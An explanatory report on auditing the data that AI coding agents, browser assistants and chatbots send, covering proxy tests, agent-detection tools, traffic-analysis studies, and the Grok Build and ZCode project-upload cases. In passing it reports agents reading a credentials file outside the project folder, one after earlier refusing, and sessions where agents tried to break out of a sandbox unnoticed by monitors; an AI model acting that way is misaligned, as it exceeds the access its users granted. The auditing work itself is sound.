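If nobody can decode the data, a cruder test is to measure how much the tool sends. cereblab filled projects ranging from 64 MB to about 12 GB with random data that doesn't compress, and found that uploads grew with project size. Upload size alone can't identify which files were sent, but if uploads grow by gigabytes when the project does, the client is sending much more than the conversation.

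### Comparing settings

Pye tested most of the tools under three conditions: with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its domains blocked at the proxy. Comparing the first two shows whether the telemetry setting has any effect. The third shows whether the tool can work without those connections. The proxy still records blocked requests, so the byte counts for that run measure what the client tried to send.

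Such a comparison is easy to get wrong. A reader called wetlink commented under cereblab's post that Grok Build ignored two switches in its settings file, then withdrew the claim because the terminal used for the test still had environment variables from earlier experiments. In Grok Build, environment variables override the settings file, which overrides instructions from the server. An auditor should therefore start every run in a fresh terminal and, if the tool keeps a log, check it to see which setting took effect.

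The same program with the same local settings can send different data on different days, because the developer can change its behavior from the server. Grok Build, for example, fetched settings from xAI that included a switch for the uploads, and xAI later stopped the uploads from its own side. It helps to save the server's reply with each run and to run the two conditions close together in time.

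The model may open different files each time, so each condition needs several runs, and comparing destinations and kinds of request is better than comparing total bytes. A flow that appears in every run with a setting on and in none with it off is good evidence that the setting works. If the flow appears in neither, the comparison doesn't show whether the setting works. wetlink's checking script for Grok Build sensibly reports a failure when it doesn't observe the behaviour it is meant to test.

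### Evidence from the program and its files

A capture covers only what happened during the test, so auditors also look at the program itself. The command "strings" prints the readable text inside a program file. For Grok Build, the output included the paths of source files in a folder named xai-data-collector and the name of a Google storage area, grok-code-session-traces. Such text gives auditors something to look for in the traffic, but it doesn't prove that the code ever runs. For example, Grok Build also contained Amazon's storage library, although the rest of cereblab's evidence pointed to Google.

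The code of some tools is easier to read. Cursor and several other AI code editors use Electron, a framework that packages web-page code with a browser engine, and free programs can unpack that code. Developers usually compress it until it is barely legible, but web addresses and the names of settings tend to stay readable.

Clients that upload in the background may also leave traces on the disk. Grok Build put its uploads in a queue folder, and cereblab copied files out of it during a run, before the client could remove them. One of them listed a file that the agent had never opened, along with its intended destination. Logs can also record queued uploads, and wetlink found 339 in Grok Build's log on one machine. Neither the queue nor the log can confirm that the data arrived. A queue empties whether uploads succeed or fail, so cereblab retracted an early inference from it and relied on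 captured requests.

Published source code, available for Codex and Grok Build, is the best guide to data flows that no test has triggered, because it shows the conditions under which they occur. Unless auditors build the program themselves, they have to trust that the installed program came from the published code. And if the code waits for a setting from the server, reading it won't show what the server will send.

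### Watching many machines

An organisation can't run this procedure on thousands of laptops, and it may not know which AI tools its staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

DNS records are the easiest place to start. Before a program can connect to api.anthropic.com, the machine has to look up the address for that name, and the organisation can log the lookup. Pye lists the domains that each of his seven tools contacted and separates the ones the tool needs from the ones that carry telemetry. A security team can raise an alert when a listed domain appears, or use an allow-list that blocks everything except the approved tools. Codex, for example, needed only api.openai.com. Cursor used the same domains for telemetry and for its main work, so filtering by domain can't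 separate them. Pye's employer sells a firewall that does this filtering, though that doesn't make his lists wrong. The lists date from 2025, and the addresses change.

A DNS log doesn't normally identify the program that made the request, but records kept on the laptop can. Canale and Soulis point to Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool that records each program's start, its network connections and, if enabled, its DNS lookups. A rule that looks for a program that contacts a model provider and then opens a command shell would catch many agents, but it would require collecting a great deal of data.

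Organisations can also send AI requests through a gateway, a server of their own that forwards each request to the model provider and can keep a readable copy. Many agents will use the gateway if the user sets one environment variable, such as OPENAI_BASE_URL. The security team can then read the full text of the requests without intercepting TLS. But the variable redirects only model requests. Telemetry and background uploads, which users are least likely to know about, can still go directly to the developer unless the network blocks them.

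Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows laptops, to find unapproved agents, including home-made scripts that call a model. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. Any agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI, and a detector that uses only the pattern of processes and connections can't tell the two apart.

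Agent Detector therefore tries to identify the service. Once an hour it lists the laptop's open connections, which Windows records as numerical addresses. It matches these to names using the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps recent lookups, or the address ranges that a provider such as Anthropic reserves for its own service. If a program is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed products, configuration files and traces of past use, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It never reads prompts or files, so a security team can use it to learn that an agent is present but would need other methods to learn what the agent sends.

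In November 2026, Canale and Soulis ran the test five times on one laptop, using 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of the five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents.

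These results overstate how well the detector works in practice, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. In real use, the hourly scan will often come too late, because an agent that keeps one connection open looks up the provider's name only once, and the DNS cache soon drops the record. Agent Detector could not identify any connection to four providers that share addresses with unrelated websites after 295 seconds, and it could no longer identify connections to OpenAI within a minute. It found an agent that connected only intermittently in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, another inside WSL, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted relay server. Commercial products are much easier to find because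 they leave files behind, and Agent Detector correctly reported all nine tools on Canale's workstation.

Monitoring also gives the employer a new collection of sensitive data. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that Uber runs on its staff's MacBooks to detect attacks involving AI agents. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, removes passwords and keys where it can, and gives only security staff access. Agent Detector collects much less, but Canale and Soulis note that even an hourly list of active tools adds up to a timeline of someone's working day. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Agent Detector shows users a notice that they have to acknowledge, but Microsoft's own tool for discovering AI agents runs silently.

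### What encrypted traffic reveals

Organisations that can't or don't want to decrypt their staff's traffic can still record the size, direction and timing of the packets. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much these reveal about AI agents. They recorded 276,417 network flows from 3,114 sessions in which agents worked on 20 tasks, and matched the traffic to the agents' own logs. In October 2026 they released the dataset, with results for 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The methods had no access to the text, and the researchers also hid the addresses at each end.

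One test was to recognise sessions in which the agent was doing something malicious, such as attacking a website. All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but the test set had 189 harmless sessions and only 20 malicious ones, so a rule that called everything harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious sessions. One of the better ones caught 85% of them and raised false alarms on 1.1% of the harmless sessions. Attacks on websites were the easiest to spot because they produce unusual traffic. Four methods caught nearly all of those attacks but none of the sessions in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to break out of a sandbox, because those sessions look like ordinary programming from the outside.

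The methods also often misidentified the kind of work an agent was doing. The best one picked the right category out of five for 72.7% of sessions, and the most common mistake was to confuse assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions. For single steps, such as a web search or writing a file, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2% across 47 types. This is far better than guessing, but not reliable enough to justify accusing an employee of anything.

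Counting bytes may be more useful for finding hidden flows than any of these classifiers. Grok Build's 5.10 GiB upload would have stood out on any network that logged how much data each laptop sent, but the upload of a small project would not. One of the bundles that cereblab captured was 152 KB, smaller than most of Claude Code's ordinary requests in Pye's test, which were between 200 and 300 KB.

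Traffic analysis doesn't require the user's or the organisation's consent, because an internet provider, or anyone else on the network path, can record the same packets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models. From packet metadata alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7%. These are laboratory figures, obtained with only 60 different prompts and an observer who had example traffic for every possible answer and knew where each exchange began and ended.

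Even so, someone can combine small clues to learn about a user. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which of 50 AI agents someone was using, and it was 86.7% accurate. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used over time, since a doctor and a software engineer will rely on different ones. The program's top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the right one 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations that use AI heavily, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people.

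## What have tests of AI coding agents found?

In the broadest test of coding agents, from July to September 2025, Pye ran seven of them through the same script on the same small game. They were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot in VS Code, Cursor, Zed, and JetBrains' Junie in PyCharm. All seven sent code to remote servers, but the other data they sent varied a lot. His results are a useful baseline for two cases from 2026, Grok Build and ZCode, in which the client packed up entire projects.

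### Seven agents on the same task

The tools differed most in how they handled telemetry.

| Tool | Telemetry setting | Telemetry when on | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junie | User must choose at first launch | 6 requests in 30 minutes | None visible |
| Gemini CLI | On by default | 8 requests | Over 100 extra requests |
| Codex | None found | Little beyond a session ID and version number | Not tested |
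| Claude Code | On by default | Almost 1,000 requests | Many extra empty requests |
| Zed | On by default | About 5 requests | None visible |
| Copilot | On by default | About 260 requests | Fewer telemetry requests |
| Cursor | None found | Many kinds of report to four addresses | Not tested |

Claude Code sent many more telemetry requests than Junie, but much of the difference comes from how the two tools grouped events. Junie sent events in batches, some of them over 20 KB, while Claude Code usually sent each event separately. The event that Pye reproduces recorded that a folder-listing tool had run successfully in 6 milliseconds. It also included the operating system, the terminal program, and identifiers for the account, organisation and session, but no code. Claude Code's telemetry totalled 2.4 MB, about as much as ten of its ordinary model requests.

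Blocking telemetry never stopped a tool from working, but it could make the traffic look more suspicious. When Pye blocked Gemini CLI's telemetry address, the volume the client tried to send there grew about 150-fold, to almost twice the volume of its model requests. Pye guesses that the client kept retrying. A security team that saw only the blocked attempts could easily conclude that the tool was trying unusually hard to send data out, although the same client had made eight requests when the connection was open.

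Copilot was the clearest case of a telemetry setting that didn't fully work. With telemetry set to "off", it still made six requests to two telemetry addresses. These requests had no content, but their headers included a client identifier and version details. The setting also didn't seem to affect requests to a third address, a Microsoft monitoring service. Strictly speaking, these were a hidden data flow, but a minor one, because they contained little more than basic system information.

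Cursor offered no telemetry switch. Pye saw no difference in telemetry between its Privacy Mode and its data-sharing mode. In both modes the client also uploaded project files in the background. One captured request held the full text of a source file from the game, and later requests sent only the changes. Each request included a marker showing whether Privacy Mode was on, which suggests that Cursor applied the setting after the data arrived. Pye is less sure of his results for Cursor than for the other tools, because Cursor sent its data in a binary format that his scripts could not fully read. New accounts started in the data-sharing mode, and users had 24 hours to switch out of it before Cursor began training on their data.

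The tools also differed in what they sent. Codex sent data only to OpenAI's addresses, and its total traffic was less than a third of Junie's or Gemini CLI's, though it was also running a different, smaller model, so the difference can't be attributed to the client alone. Zed sent an autocomplete request every few characters, containing the open file and recent changes to other files, so it sent users' code even if they never typed a prompt. Junie's context included the full paths of recently viewed files and every change made during the session. Pye had selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in Junie's menu, but the client also sent text to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to summarise its steps.

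At the end of the script, Pye asked each agent to list the contents of his Amazon credentials file, which was outside the project folder. Codex and Zed read it without asking for confirmation, though Zed then warned him that credentials were in the chat. Junie, Claude Code and Cursor usually needed one confirmation, while Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. Pye had asked for the file, so none of these data flows was hidden, but they show that the project folder isn't a reliable boundary. A refusal isn't reliable protection either, since Copilot eventually read a forbidden file in a later test by Akhond and colleagues.

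Pye's counts describe versions from August 2025, such as Claude Code 1.0.85 and Cursor 1.5.9, so they are a poor guide to what those programs send today. The best-documented changes since then are in disclosure and policy. During the test, Anthropic changed its consumer privacy policy, giving users until September 28, 2025 to opt out of training. OpenAI has since described Codex's requests in detail. In 2026, Cursor published a technical account of its index, which confirms Pye's observation that the first indexing uploads every file and later ones send only what has changed.

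Pye did not report any tool uploading a project's version history, but he wasn't looking for that, and the game was so small that such an upload would not have stood out by size.

### Grok Build

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build on a Mac in July 2026, signed in with an ordinary consumer account. The client sent data through two channels. One carried the model requests. The other carried uploads bound for Google Cloud storage.

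Files that the agent read went through both channels. One captured model request, 48 KB long, contained two fake passwords from a secrets file exactly as cereblab had written them. The session archive that the client prepared for the storage channel also contained them. cereblab concedes that a cloud agent has to send the files it reads. That need makes a stored copy harder to justify, because the model had already received the passwords in its request. A developer might want such an archive to restore sessions or fix faults, but users would need to know about it.

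The storage channel also carried files that the agent had never read. The 5.10 GiB upload came from a project with about 12 GB of random data and was about 27,800 times the size of the session's five model requests, which totaled 192 KB. Most of it went in 73 chunks of roughly 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every one. cereblab stopped recording while the uploads were still running, so 5.10 GiB is a minimum.

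The order of events in that log is even stronger evidence than the ratio. Partway through, the free account reached its usage limit and xAI's server began refusing model requests, but 76 storage requests succeeded after that. The client kept copying the project after the model stopped responding, so the copying can't have been part of producing an answer.

The marker that cereblab recovered from a bundle helps show which files left the machine, which random data can't do. In that run, the agent was told only to reply "OK" and open nothing, yet the bundle held all 47 files and the history of four commits (saved sets of changes). A second project, with a different marker, gave the same result.

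The uploads continued with "Improve the model" turned off, and xAI's server kept indicating to the client that they were enabled, for files of up to 1 GiB each. Usage events also went to Mixpanel, an outside analytics company.

Besides training, cereblab's list of things the test did not prove covers these gaps:

- The recording stopped before the 12 GB project finished, so nobody saw an upload of that size complete.
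- Only the log of the 12 GB run survives. cereblab watched the smaller runs live, including one in which the client sent data straight to Google's servers, but did not keep the logs.
- The statement that xAI had not documented the uploads rests on the installation script and quickstart guide, not on a search of everything xAI had published.
- cereblab found no setting that stopped the uploads but did not try every type of account and configuration.

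cereblab also retracted a first reading, that the largest uploads had failed. None of these gaps touches the central finding, because the bundle came from a recorded request that the server had accepted, and anyone with the file can rebuild the project from it. The gap about documentation is the one that xAI could most easily have closed, by pointing to a page that described the upload.

### xAI's response

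xAI stopped the uploads with a change on its own server, which protected all users at once, including those who never update their software. But as long as the upload code stayed in the program, xAI could have turned the uploads back on the same way, without an update that users could notice.

The company also added a "/privacy" command. cereblab examined the client's network traffic and found that the command controlled how long xAI kept data but did not limit what the client sent. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything the tool had already uploaded, but on July 14 cereblab listed the deletion as not yet confirmed. xAI then published the client's source code, so outsiders can now look for the code that uploads data.

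cereblab's comparison with Codex and Claude Code, neither of which uploaded a bundle, matters here because it shows that competing products did the same kind of work without the copy.

### ZCode's locked archive

In September 2026, a software engineer who writes as ferstar found a similar design in ZCode, the desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. He was clearing space on his laptop when he noticed that ZCode's folder took up more than 700 MB. According to *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), 313 MB of that was an encrypted archive of a commercial project. ZCode had excluded some folders, including the one for downloaded software packages, and packed the remaining 345 MB into the archive. A status record beside it showed 564 failed attempts to upload it.

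ferstar unpacked the client's code to work out where the archive was going:

1. The client asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with a storage location, temporary credentials, a size limit and a public encryption key.
2. The client compresses the project and encrypts it with a new one-time key. It then encrypts the one-time key with the server's public key.
3. The client sends the result directly to storage on Alibaba Cloud, bypassing Z.ai's own servers.
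4. Alibaba's service notifies Z.ai that the file has arrived.

Only the private key that matches the server's public key can recover the one-time key, and Z.ai never sends the private key to the user's machine. So neither ferstar nor ZCode itself could open the archive on ferstar's disk. This second layer of encryption would also have hidden any canary from an auditor using a proxy.

ferstar knew what was inside because the client had left an unencrypted list of the contents. It covered 42,411 files. The project's .git folder, where Git keeps its records, made up 86.6% of the data. Reports of the case often describe this as the project's history, which is only partly right. The largest share, 196.1 MB, was a cache of large binary files. The saved versions of the code took up 102.2 MB. The current code and documents came to only about 13% of the total, or 46 MB.

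The history is still the part most likely to cause trouble. If someone commits a password by mistake and deletes it the next day, it stays in the history. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) points out that abandoned features and internal server names survive in the same way.

Neither of the two relevant settings in ZCode version 3.12.3 stopped the client from making or uploading snapshots, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026), a detailed reconstruction of the case on the Chinese business site Huxiu. One setting controlled whether Z.ai could train on the user's data, and the other controlled whether its server indexed a snapshot that had already arrived. A snapshot could start before every prompt, and one session log recorded 62 snapshot events. About half an hour after ferstar deleted the archive, ZCode made a new one, and the failure count rose to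 565. He eventually locked the folder so that the program could not write to it.

Z.ai's privacy policy at the time covered text, files and code that users submitted in conversation, and users would not expect that to include a whole project and its history. The one public trace of the feature was in a ZCode release note from September 16, which listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads", according to 杨 (2026) in *企业发函追责，智谱 ZCode 事件进入“合规拷问”*. The line was removed after the story broke, the article reports. A user who read it could have guessed that ZCode was uploading snapshots, but it hardly counts as disclosure. It does show that Z.ai's engineers were maintaining the uploader as a normal part of the product.

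### What actually reached Z.ai

Router records confirmed that the 313 MB archive never left ferstar's machine, though the 564 attempts are evidence of what the client was built to do. The only upload his records show as received was a snapshot of a public project, with 538 files and a compressed size of about 15 KB.

Other users may have had more data uploaded. Stan cites a South China Morning Post report in which another blogger, Feng Ruohang, described seeing at least three files uploaded. 杨, drawing on the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports more cautiously that Feng examined four snapshots and found that the server had confirmed receiving at least one. The two figures may refer to different things, and the second is safer to rely on.

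The largest claim comes from Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a small software company founded in April 2026. Its representative, a Mr Wang, told 红星资本局 that ZCode had uploaded six of the company's workspaces, containing 34,549 files and about 425 MB (*智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复*, 2026). When 红星资本局 asked Z.ai about the company's letter and claims, a staff member called them untrue.

Chengming's figures are plausible but need more support than press interviews. In another interview, China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *“发生得很突然”，机密信息被泄露？* (2026), the company said its largest workspace was 410 MB. 虎嗅网 attributes the failure of ferstar's 313 MB archive partly to its size, which raises the question of how a larger workspace was uploaded. Chengming's files may have compressed much better, or the server, which sends a size limit with each permission, may have set a different one. The status records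 on Chengming's machines or Z.ai's storage logs could settle the matter.

### Z.ai's explanation and fix

Z.ai apologised to its user group on the afternoon of September 18, hours after ferstar's post. It attributed the problem to a code indexing feature, which it said supported session recovery, rollback to earlier versions, and Repo Wiki, a tool that generates a written guide to a project. Z.ai said that creating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload, and that the feature had been on by default after its launch. It also said that it deleted uploaded data as soon as the page was ready, and that the problem was fixed.

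This explanation accounts for some of the evidence. A server must read a project to write a guide to it, so it makes sense for the server to hold the key. ferstar argued that a server-only key has exactly one purpose, letting the server read the code at any time. That goes a little too far, because the encryption also kept Alibaba, which ran the storage, from reading the files. He is right, though, that a server-only key makes no sense for recovery and rollback, since users can't restore a project from an archive they can't open. But the wiki doesn't explain why the client took snapshots before ordinary prompts. And Chengming's representative told China Newsweek that the company had never used the indexing feature and had its privacy setting on.

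By September 20, Z.ai was offering version 3.14.0, in which ferstar found no upload code. The server address that had issued upload permissions now returned an error. This fix is more thorough than xAI's remote switch, because users who install the new version no longer have an uploader that anyone could turn back on.

The next day Z.ai apologised again and published ZCode's source code. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports that the published project had only two commits. Outsiders can therefore read the repaired program but can't use the published code to trace when the uploader appeared or how it changed. The missing history would help someone find out whether their code was uploaded in, say, August.

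Z.ai also brought in two outside bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. The security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and its contents. According to the statement reproduced in 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026), NSFOCUS also found no remaining function in version 3.14.0 that could trigger snapshots or send files out. Both checks took place after the repair, so they can't show what the storage held before. Whether outsiders can verify a deletion at all is a separate question.

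Z.ai promised to publish a full assessment report and monthly security audit reports on the code, according to *智谱回应数据隐私争议*, a news item from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). On September 24, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that the full reports were still undisclosed. Z.ai had also not disclosed whether anyone had opened or decrypted the uploaded code, a question that matters more to affected customers.

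### The letter from Taiyuan

Chengming sent Z.ai a formal letter on September 19 with 12 demands and a deadline of October 10. Chengming wanted Z.ai to delete the data, along with any backups and derived material, and to certify the deletion. It asked where the data had gone and who held the private key, and requested logs of every access, download and export. It also reserved the right to sue and to complain to regulators.

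In its letter, Chengming asked whether its data had left China, an issue the technical reports had not covered. Its contract is with Z.ai's Beijing company, but it found the client contacting a Singapore entity. 杨 found that ZCode's English privacy policy describes personal data as usually processed in Singapore. If personal data did leave the country, Chinese law would have required Z.ai to tell people about the foreign recipient and get their separate consent. A software engineer's consent might not have helped Z.ai anyway, because an engineer who clicks "agree" can't give away an employer's trade secrets.

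Chengming doubted that Z.ai had fixed the problem, partly because it had detected uploads in the early hours of September 18. This is weak evidence, because Z.ai could have made the repair between then and its apology at 17:44 that day. The uploads do show that version 3.12.3, which Z.ai had released two days earlier, did not fix the problem. By September 20, Z.ai had contacted Chengming to arrange talks but had not replied in writing.

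### Did the work require these files?

Developers of cloud agents can fairly argue that a model can't work on code it hasn't received. This argument is harder to apply to large projects, because nobody knows in advance which files a task will need. 虎嗅网 describes three common solutions. An agent can search the project locally and send only the relevant pieces, though it may miss a file that matters indirectly. The client can build an index, as Cursor does. Or the developer can copy the project to a cloud machine and let the agent work there. All three are legitimate if users know which one the tool uses.

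Grok Build and ZCode each worked as a local agent that sent files when the model needed them, but also copied the project in the background as if it were a cloud workspace. The defence covers sending files the model needs, but not the background copying.

Bingsheng Zhang, a cybersecurity researcher at Zhejiang University, gave China Newsweek a better defence of ZCode, saying that uploading Git history before an AI changes code is common practice because it lets users go back if the AI gets something wrong. He added, correctly, that asking for permission at every step would make the tools much less useful. But undoing a change doesn't require a copy on someone else's server, since the Git history is already on the user's disk. Cursor's checkpoints, which serve the same purpose, stay on the user's machine and save only the files that the agent modified. The best counterexample is ZCode itself,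 since version 3.14.0 still creates checkpoints locally but no longer uploads them.

Repo Wiki is the one feature that could justify sending a whole project, and only for users who wanted a wiki. The wiki would have required the current code, and perhaps some of the history to explain why the code looks the way it does, but not cached binary files or the log of local Git operations.

Neither case proves bad intent. Yuan Bo, a senior cybersecurity engineer whom China Newsweek also interviewed, thinks that many technology companies are insensitive to information security and don't set out to violate users' rights. That is believable, and it would explain why ZCode's uploader retried hundreds of times, apparently without anyone asking whether it should. But it doesn't give users a reason to accept the feature.

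Pye and cereblab tested several coding agents that apparently didn't copy whole projects, so the two bad cases don't show that most agents do. But an agent could copy projects without anyone noticing. ferstar found ZCode's uploader because his laptop had a small disk and the upload kept failing, which left a 313 MB file behind. The upload that succeeded was so small that he would have had little reason to look for it.

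Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist quoted in 中国新闻周刊's *明星公司，摊上事儿了* (2026), suggests a sensible standard: build the index on the user's machine, upload only the code the model needs, and leave out Git history, keys and configuration files by default. This would not have been hard for Z.ai, because ZCode already had a list of folders to skip when it packed a project. Adding .git to that list would have removed 86.6% of ferstar's archive.

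## What do chatbots and browser assistants pass on?

Browser assistants collect the pages a user visits, which can include a patient portal or a half-finished tax form. Chatbots on the web receive only what people type or upload, but most of their developers have put other companies' tracking scripts on the page. Auditors of browser assistants therefore mainly examine the data that reaches the developer, while auditors of chatbot websites mainly examine the data that these scripts send to companies such as Google and Meta.

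### Assistants that read the page

Most browser assistants are extensions, small programs that users add to Chrome or another browser. One part runs in the background, and the other is a script that the extension inserts into the pages the user opens. The script can read the DOM (document object model), the browser's working copy of the page, which includes text the user hasn't scrolled to. It can also read what the user has typed into a form.

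Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded the traffic of nine browser assistants. UC Davis, where several of the researchers work, lists them as Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA.AI, TinaMind and Copilot. The assistants typically relied on remote servers instead of a model inside the browser. When the user typed a query into a search engine, some assistants also answered it unprompted, so their developers received those searches too.

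The researchers also used the assistants on private pages. Some assistants sent their developers part of the page and others sent the full DOM. Merlin went furthest because it also collected what the user had typed into forms. It collected medical records from a university health portal, student records from a course website, and a social security number entered on a page of the US tax agency. An assistant needs the text of a page to summarise it, but not the user's social security number.

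Merlin, Sider and TinaMind also sent identifiers for the user and the chat to Google Analytics, a third-party service that measures how people use websites. Merlin sent Google Analytics the user's query too. HARPA.AI and Copilot stored the full chat history in the browser's own database. Storing it there doesn't send it upstream, but the history remains after the user closes the browser.

The researchers then tested whether the assistants built a profile of the user, which traffic alone can't show. They first let the assistant see information that pointed to a location, age, gender, wealth and set of interests. Next, they asked it questions to find out whether it had picked these up, and checked whether it tailored other answers to them. They did this both in the browsing context where the information had appeared and outside it.

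In Vekaria and colleagues' search tests, Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot profiled the user on all five attributes and used the profile in and out of context. HARPA.AI personalised its answers only in context. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling or personalisation.

Results from outside the original context are stronger evidence that an assistant keeps what it learns about the user. An assistant that mentions the user's age a moment after seeing it may be rereading the conversation, but one that uses it somewhere else must have kept it. The test can't show whether the developer uses the profile for anything else, such as advertising. It also can't show that Perplexity and TinaMind keep no profiles, because a developer could keep a profile that its model never uses.

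### An AI browser in court

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant. The most detailed public account of what it sends comes from a lawsuit rather than a test. On November 27, 2026, two Californians, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, sued Perplexity in federal court. They allege that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off its access to their browsing history.

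Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026) summarises how the plaintiffs think Comet sends these URLs to Perplexity. Comet comes with several preinstalled extensions. One watches the active tab and passes each new URL to another, which sends it to Perplexity with device and visitor identifiers. The server address that receives the URLs has "autosuggest" in its name, and the plaintiffs accept that the apparent purpose is to prepare suggested prompts such as "Summarize this article". They argue that this can't justify sending URLs while the assistant's panel is closed. They also say the reports stop in a tab once the user starts talking to the assistant there.

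A full web address often contains the words someone searched for. Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to look up medical symptoms, and Martin says she used it to research child custody proceedings.

Perplexity had not answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny reviewed it. The company could argue that the setting limits what the assistant may do with the browsing history and was never meant to stop suggestions, much as "Improve the model" in Grok Build controlled training but not uploads. It would have more trouble defending the assurances that the plaintiffs say it displays under the switch, which are that browsing data is "stored only on your device by default" and that Comet sends data "only when necessary to complete your request".

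An auditor could easily check the claim by visiting a page with a canary in its address, with the setting off and the assistant closed. But the complaint includes no independent test results and doesn't identify the versions of Comet it describes, so the allegations remain unproven.

### How a page title reveals a conversation

When a web page opens, a tracker such as the Meta Pixel typically sends the page's title and address to the tracker's owner, often with a cookie that identifies the browser. Chatbot websites usually give each conversation its own page, with a title generated from the user's question, so a tracker that reports page titles will also report what people are asking about.

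Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, 25 general and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They started one harmless and one sensitive conversation on each chatbot and switched between them. With the general chatbots, for example, they asked about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts and titles, and counted only analytics, advertising and other tracking companies as recipients.

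Researchers found that 21 chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompt. These totals seem to count iAsk twice, because the researchers tested its study tool and companion mode separately. Results also varied by subject, and among the seven health chatbots only iAsk's companion mode sent titles or prompts to trackers. The researchers write that legal chatbots leaked prompts about immigration status, but their breakdown by product lists only titles for the two chatbots concerned.

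To find what triggered each transmission, the researchers used a modified browser that logs every operation a script performs. They repeated the test on nine general chatbots, trying one action at a time. All nine disclosed the title when the user opened an earlier conversation, because the trackers treated this as a visit to a new page. Six had already disclosed the title or the prompt when the user submitted the question. A test that only sent one prompt would have missed the other three, QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation also sent its title to Google Analytics.

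You.com put the whole prompt in the page's URL, where any tracker that reads URLs could pick it up. For each prompt a user submitted, the site sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it.

Of the 13 general chatbots that disclosed conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, either as plain text or as a hash. A hashed email address still lets a company recognise the user elsewhere, since it is the same on every website. In eight cases the same company received both the email address and the conversation. Writesonic and You.com sent both in a single request, and four others sent them in requests that shared an identifier. Nothing in the traffic from the other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, linked the email address to the conversation, although the company might still match them by internet address.

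These results come from sessions in the eastern United States in which the researchers accepted every cookie request. Users elsewhere, or users who refuse cookies, may encounter fewer trackers.

### Session recording

Some websites also use session recording (or session replay) tools, which let the site's owner watch a reconstruction of what a visitor saw and did. The tool copies the content of the page, which on a chatbot's website includes the conversation, and records later changes to the page, clicks and scrolling.

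In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots, using a new account for each. Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the prompt and parts of the answer as readable text to Microsoft Clarity, a recording tool. Clarity also received the account's name and email address, because they appeared on the page.

The researchers decompressed the traffic and searched it for the prompt, the conversation's title and address, and the account's details, including encoded and hashed copies. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared some information with a third party, and 15 shared the conversation's address or identifier.

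Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, also used Clarity, but the researchers found no readable conversation in that traffic. It contained message identifiers and the order of the messages. A developer can therefore record how people use a chatbot without copying what they write. Jazlan and colleagues recommend masking the text if a site uses such a tool at all.

Other tools received identifying details without recording the screen. Claude and Mistral used a customer-support widget from Intercom, which received the user's name and email address as soon as the page loaded. Character.AI sent email addresses to an error-monitoring service and set it to record the user's IP address as well, though error reports rarely need either. Perplexity sent a hash of the email address to Singular, an advertising analytics company.

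The two studies got different results for Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. Jazlan and colleagues caught these three sending whole exchanges, but Bekos and colleagues did not find them sending prompts to trackers. The developers may have changed their settings between the tests. The difference could also come from the search method. Bekos and colleagues describe searching for prompts and titles as plain text and in the encoding used for web addresses, which would miss compressed recordings. Their count of nine chatbots is therefore better read as a minimum.

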